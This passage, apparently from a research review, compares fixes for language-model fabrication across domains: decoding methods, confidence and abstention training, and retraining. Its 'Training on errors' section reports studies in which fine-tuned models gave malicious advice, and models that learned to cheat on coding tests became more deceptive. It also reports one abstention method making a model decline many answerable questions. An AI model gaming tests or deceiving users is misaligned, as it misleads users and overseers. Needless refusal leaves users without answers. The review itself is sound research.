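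DoLa, one of the four, compares token scores from early and late layers and favours tokens whose scores rise in the later layers, which are supposed to hold more factual knowledge. A selective version does this only when the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. Contrastive decoding favours tokens that score higher under a stronger model than under a weaker one. Nudging takes the next token from a second model whenever the first model's most likely token has a probability below 0.4.

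The table shows the average share of package names that the models invented. The last column leaves out two DeepSeek-Coder models, on which several methods failed badly.

| Method | All eight models | Without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random choice of tokens | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| Always the most probable token | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 23.1% |
| Selective DoLa | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | 23.7% |
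| Nudging | 26.5% | 17.1% |
| Model revises its own answer | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Retrieval | 18.1% | 17.3% |

With DoLa, the DeepSeek models invented 54% to 91% of the names they gave. In the other six models, DoLa and contrastive decoding did better than random sampling but worse than always taking the most probable token. Any benefit may therefore have come from less randomness rather than better use of knowledge. This comparison is rough. Two of the eight models have identical rates for random sampling and for taking the most probable token in all four languages, which suggests a copying error.

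Nudging carried over to packages in the six other models, where it matched retrieval. The second model was the largest in the same family, so it may have known more packages. Nudging also had side effects. With it, 29% of the Rust programs written by the larger DeepSeek model contained syntax errors.

Even within code, no defence worked everywhere. Retrieval lowered the rate of invented names by 11 to 25 percentage points in Python, Ruby and Rust but raised it by 13 points in JavaScript. But when the researchers put invented package names into the prompts, retrieval gave the lowest rate in JavaScript for five of the eight models. A fix can therefore reduce one type of error and increase another within a single domain.

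### Training models to state their confidence

If models fabricate in every domain because they present guesses as fact, training a model to report its uncertainty about trivia should also make it less overconfident about drugs and code. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) tests this with Llama-3-8B. The model answered trivia questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to a probability p. They gave the model a reward of log p for a right answer and log(1 − p) for a wrong one.

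If an answer has a chance q of being right, the average reward is

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is highest when p equals q. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 70% earns −0.61 on average (using natural logarithms), while 95% earns −0.93. Overconfidence costs the model more than it gains. The training rewarded only the confidence, not the answer, and accuracy hardly changed.

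Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, tested transfer between maths and code in Qwen3-8B. One method they compared, RLCR, gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

Both studies measured calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps. The table shows calibration error before and after training, which used RLCR for maths and code.

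| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding Doubt* | Trivia | Trivia | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | Trivia | Medical exam | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | Trivia | Common sense | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |
| Fan and colleagues | Code | Code | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.69 → 0.82 |
| Fan and colleagues | Maths | Code | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
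| Fan and colleagues | Maths | Maths | 0.47 → 0.16 | 0.64 → 0.83 |
| Fan and colleagues | Code | Maths | 0.47 → 0.17 | 0.64 → 0.82 |

Training on trivia removed about three quarters of the calibration error on the medical exam, but this overstates how useful the model's stated confidence became. The model got about half of the medical questions right, so stating 50% confidence in every answer would also have brought the error close to zero. It did learn to tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent (AUROC 0.66), though much less well than on trivia. General caution seems to have carried over better than the ability to spot particular errors.

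The ability to spot errors carried over almost completely between maths and code. These tasks are more alike, since in both the model works through a problem and can check its steps. Code counted as wrong if it failed tests, whether or not it contained invented packages or functions.

Some of the improvement did not come from confidence training. When Fan and colleagues rewarded the model only for right answers in maths, its calibration error on code still fell from 0.42 to 0.32, more than half of the improvement with RLCR. One likely reason is that the model solved more of the coding problems, which brought its accuracy closer to its high confidence. The model was also two to three percentage points less accurate with RLCR than with the simpler reward, in both maths and code.

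Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model on maths with five confidence methods and tested it on eight other question sets, most of them factual. With RLCR, calibration error on these sets fell from 0.47 to 0.31, but AUROC rose only from 0.66 to 0.69, compared with a rise from 0.72 to 0.82 in maths. Another method, C3RL, did not reduce calibration error on the eight other sets.

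The researchers found that the model began with high confidence in nearly every answer, so it rarely gave low values during training and had little chance to learn when to use them. They added an earlier training stage with examples spread evenly over the confidence range. This lowered calibration error on the other questions to between 0.17 and 0.19 with all five methods. AUROC remained between 0.63 and 0.74, so confidence was only a moderate guide to which answers were wrong.

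These experiments suggest that overconfidence is partly a general habit, as one would expect if training rewards guessing in every subject. A model's ability to identify its wrong answers seems to depend more on the subject or skill. None of the three studies tested citations.

### Training models to abstain

*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for admitting when it could not answer and explaining what information was missing. Across eight subject areas, it declined unanswerable questions more often than the original model, and its accuracy on answerable ones stayed about the same or improved slightly. We would expect this result if the tendency to guess were shared across subjects.

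*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports that such models lose more accuracy when they answer questions with the help of retrieved documents, a setting that differs from their training. Abstain-R1's accuracy was 44.9%, compared with 49.1% for the original model. With another method, Trust-Align, a 7-billion-weight model correctly declined 89.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 57.0%. But it then attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%.

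The study's other set-ups all attempted at least 78.7% of the answerable questions, and the best of them correctly declined 87.7% of the unanswerable ones. Trust-Align therefore made the model decline more often, but did not make it much better at choosing when to decline. A developer who measured only false answers would think the fix had carried over.

In *You Only Pass Once* (2026), how well the fix carried over depended on the training task. Researchers trained a small component on top of a 7-billion-weight model to answer or abstain, then tested it on questions about how a scene would most plausibly continue. It made the right choice in 72.6% of cases after training on questions about the most plausible explanation for an event, and in 68.2% after training on factual questions that require several steps. The second result was slightly below the 70.2% that the untrained model reached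 when the prompt offered abstention as an option.

In the more successful case, the component's abstention score still separated the new questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.93. The losses came from its choice of answers and from the rule for turning scores into decisions. Developers may therefore be able to recover part of the loss by using labelled examples from the new domain to set a new cut-off.

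### Training on errors

Researchers can also test for a shared mechanism by trying to make a model worse. If one fault causes fabrication everywhere, training that aggravates it in medicine should also lead to more invented software packages. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment at OpenAI, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and science, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then trained copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and others on secure or insecure code.

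Models trained on the wrong answers or the insecure code all behaved badly on unrelated questions, while those trained on the correct versions did not. For example, when a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

However, the main test measured malicious, illegal or unethical answers, not fabrications, and the evidence on factual errors is mixed. Models trained on insecure code were notably less likely to give incorrect answers than those trained on wrong advice. The researchers also found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

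Models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems hallucinated more and were more deceptive, although none of their answers counted as malicious on the main test. This result is the most relevant because the setup is closer to ordinary development, where developers reward models for passing tests and a model can learn to pass them by cheating.

The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including dishonest and sarcastic ones. They think training on wrong answers strengthens the characters most likely to give them, along with those characters' other habits. This would explain why a learned habit of giving bad answers spreads across subjects. But ordinary fabrication occurs in models that developers have trained to be correct, and it is more common for rare facts. The spread of a learned habit therefore doesn't show that "huggingface-cli"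 and "dimicillin" have the same cause.

Even harmless training can make a model fabricate more. *SEAT* (2025) reports that after ordinary training on new facts, Llama-3-8B answered questions about unfamiliar things that it had previously declined to answer. Its internal activity for known and unknown things also became harder to tell apart. If training on wrong medical answers led a model to invent more software packages, researchers would therefore have to compare it with training on an equal number of correct medical answers to tell whether the errors caused the increase.

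Researchers could then check which packages the model got wrong. A model that had learned to give bad answers should start inventing functions even for packages it knows well. A model with a weaker check on its own knowledge should make most of its new errors on rare packages, where it would previously have abstained, and only this pattern would resemble ordinary fabrication.

Wang and Dupré la Tour's team also tried to repair a model trained on insecure code. After 35 steps of training on correct health answers, only 0.5% of its answers on the main test were still malicious or unethical, compared with 0.1% after training on secure code. The health training therefore carried over to the model's general behaviour, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

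### What to test before relying on a fix

The table omits the suppression of individual neurons, which has not reliably reduced errors even in the domain where researchers found the neurons.

| Fix | Domain of origin | Evidence of carry-over | What a developer should test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing only names on a list (*PackMonitor*) | Python install commands | Untested elsewhere, but should work wherever a complete list exists | Whether the list is complete and safe, and whether the names suit the task |
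| Editing blocks of weights (Liu and colleagues) | Package recommendations | Benefit fell from 65% to 13% within code; untested outside it | Invented papers and drugs, and how often the model still names real ones |
| Changing how the model chooses tokens | General facts | Nudging helped with packages in six of eight models; DoLa did not beat a simple baseline | Each model and language separately, including syntax errors |
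| Training stated confidence | Trivia, maths or code | Calibration usually improved in new domains; spotting errors improved less, except between maths and code | AUROC in the new domain as well as calibration |
| Training abstention | Mixed questions | Models declined more in new settings, sometimes at a high cost | The share of answerable questions the model still gets right |
| Retraining on correct answers | Health | Removed most malicious answers from a model trained on insecure code, but corrected the code less well | The original fault as well as general behaviour |
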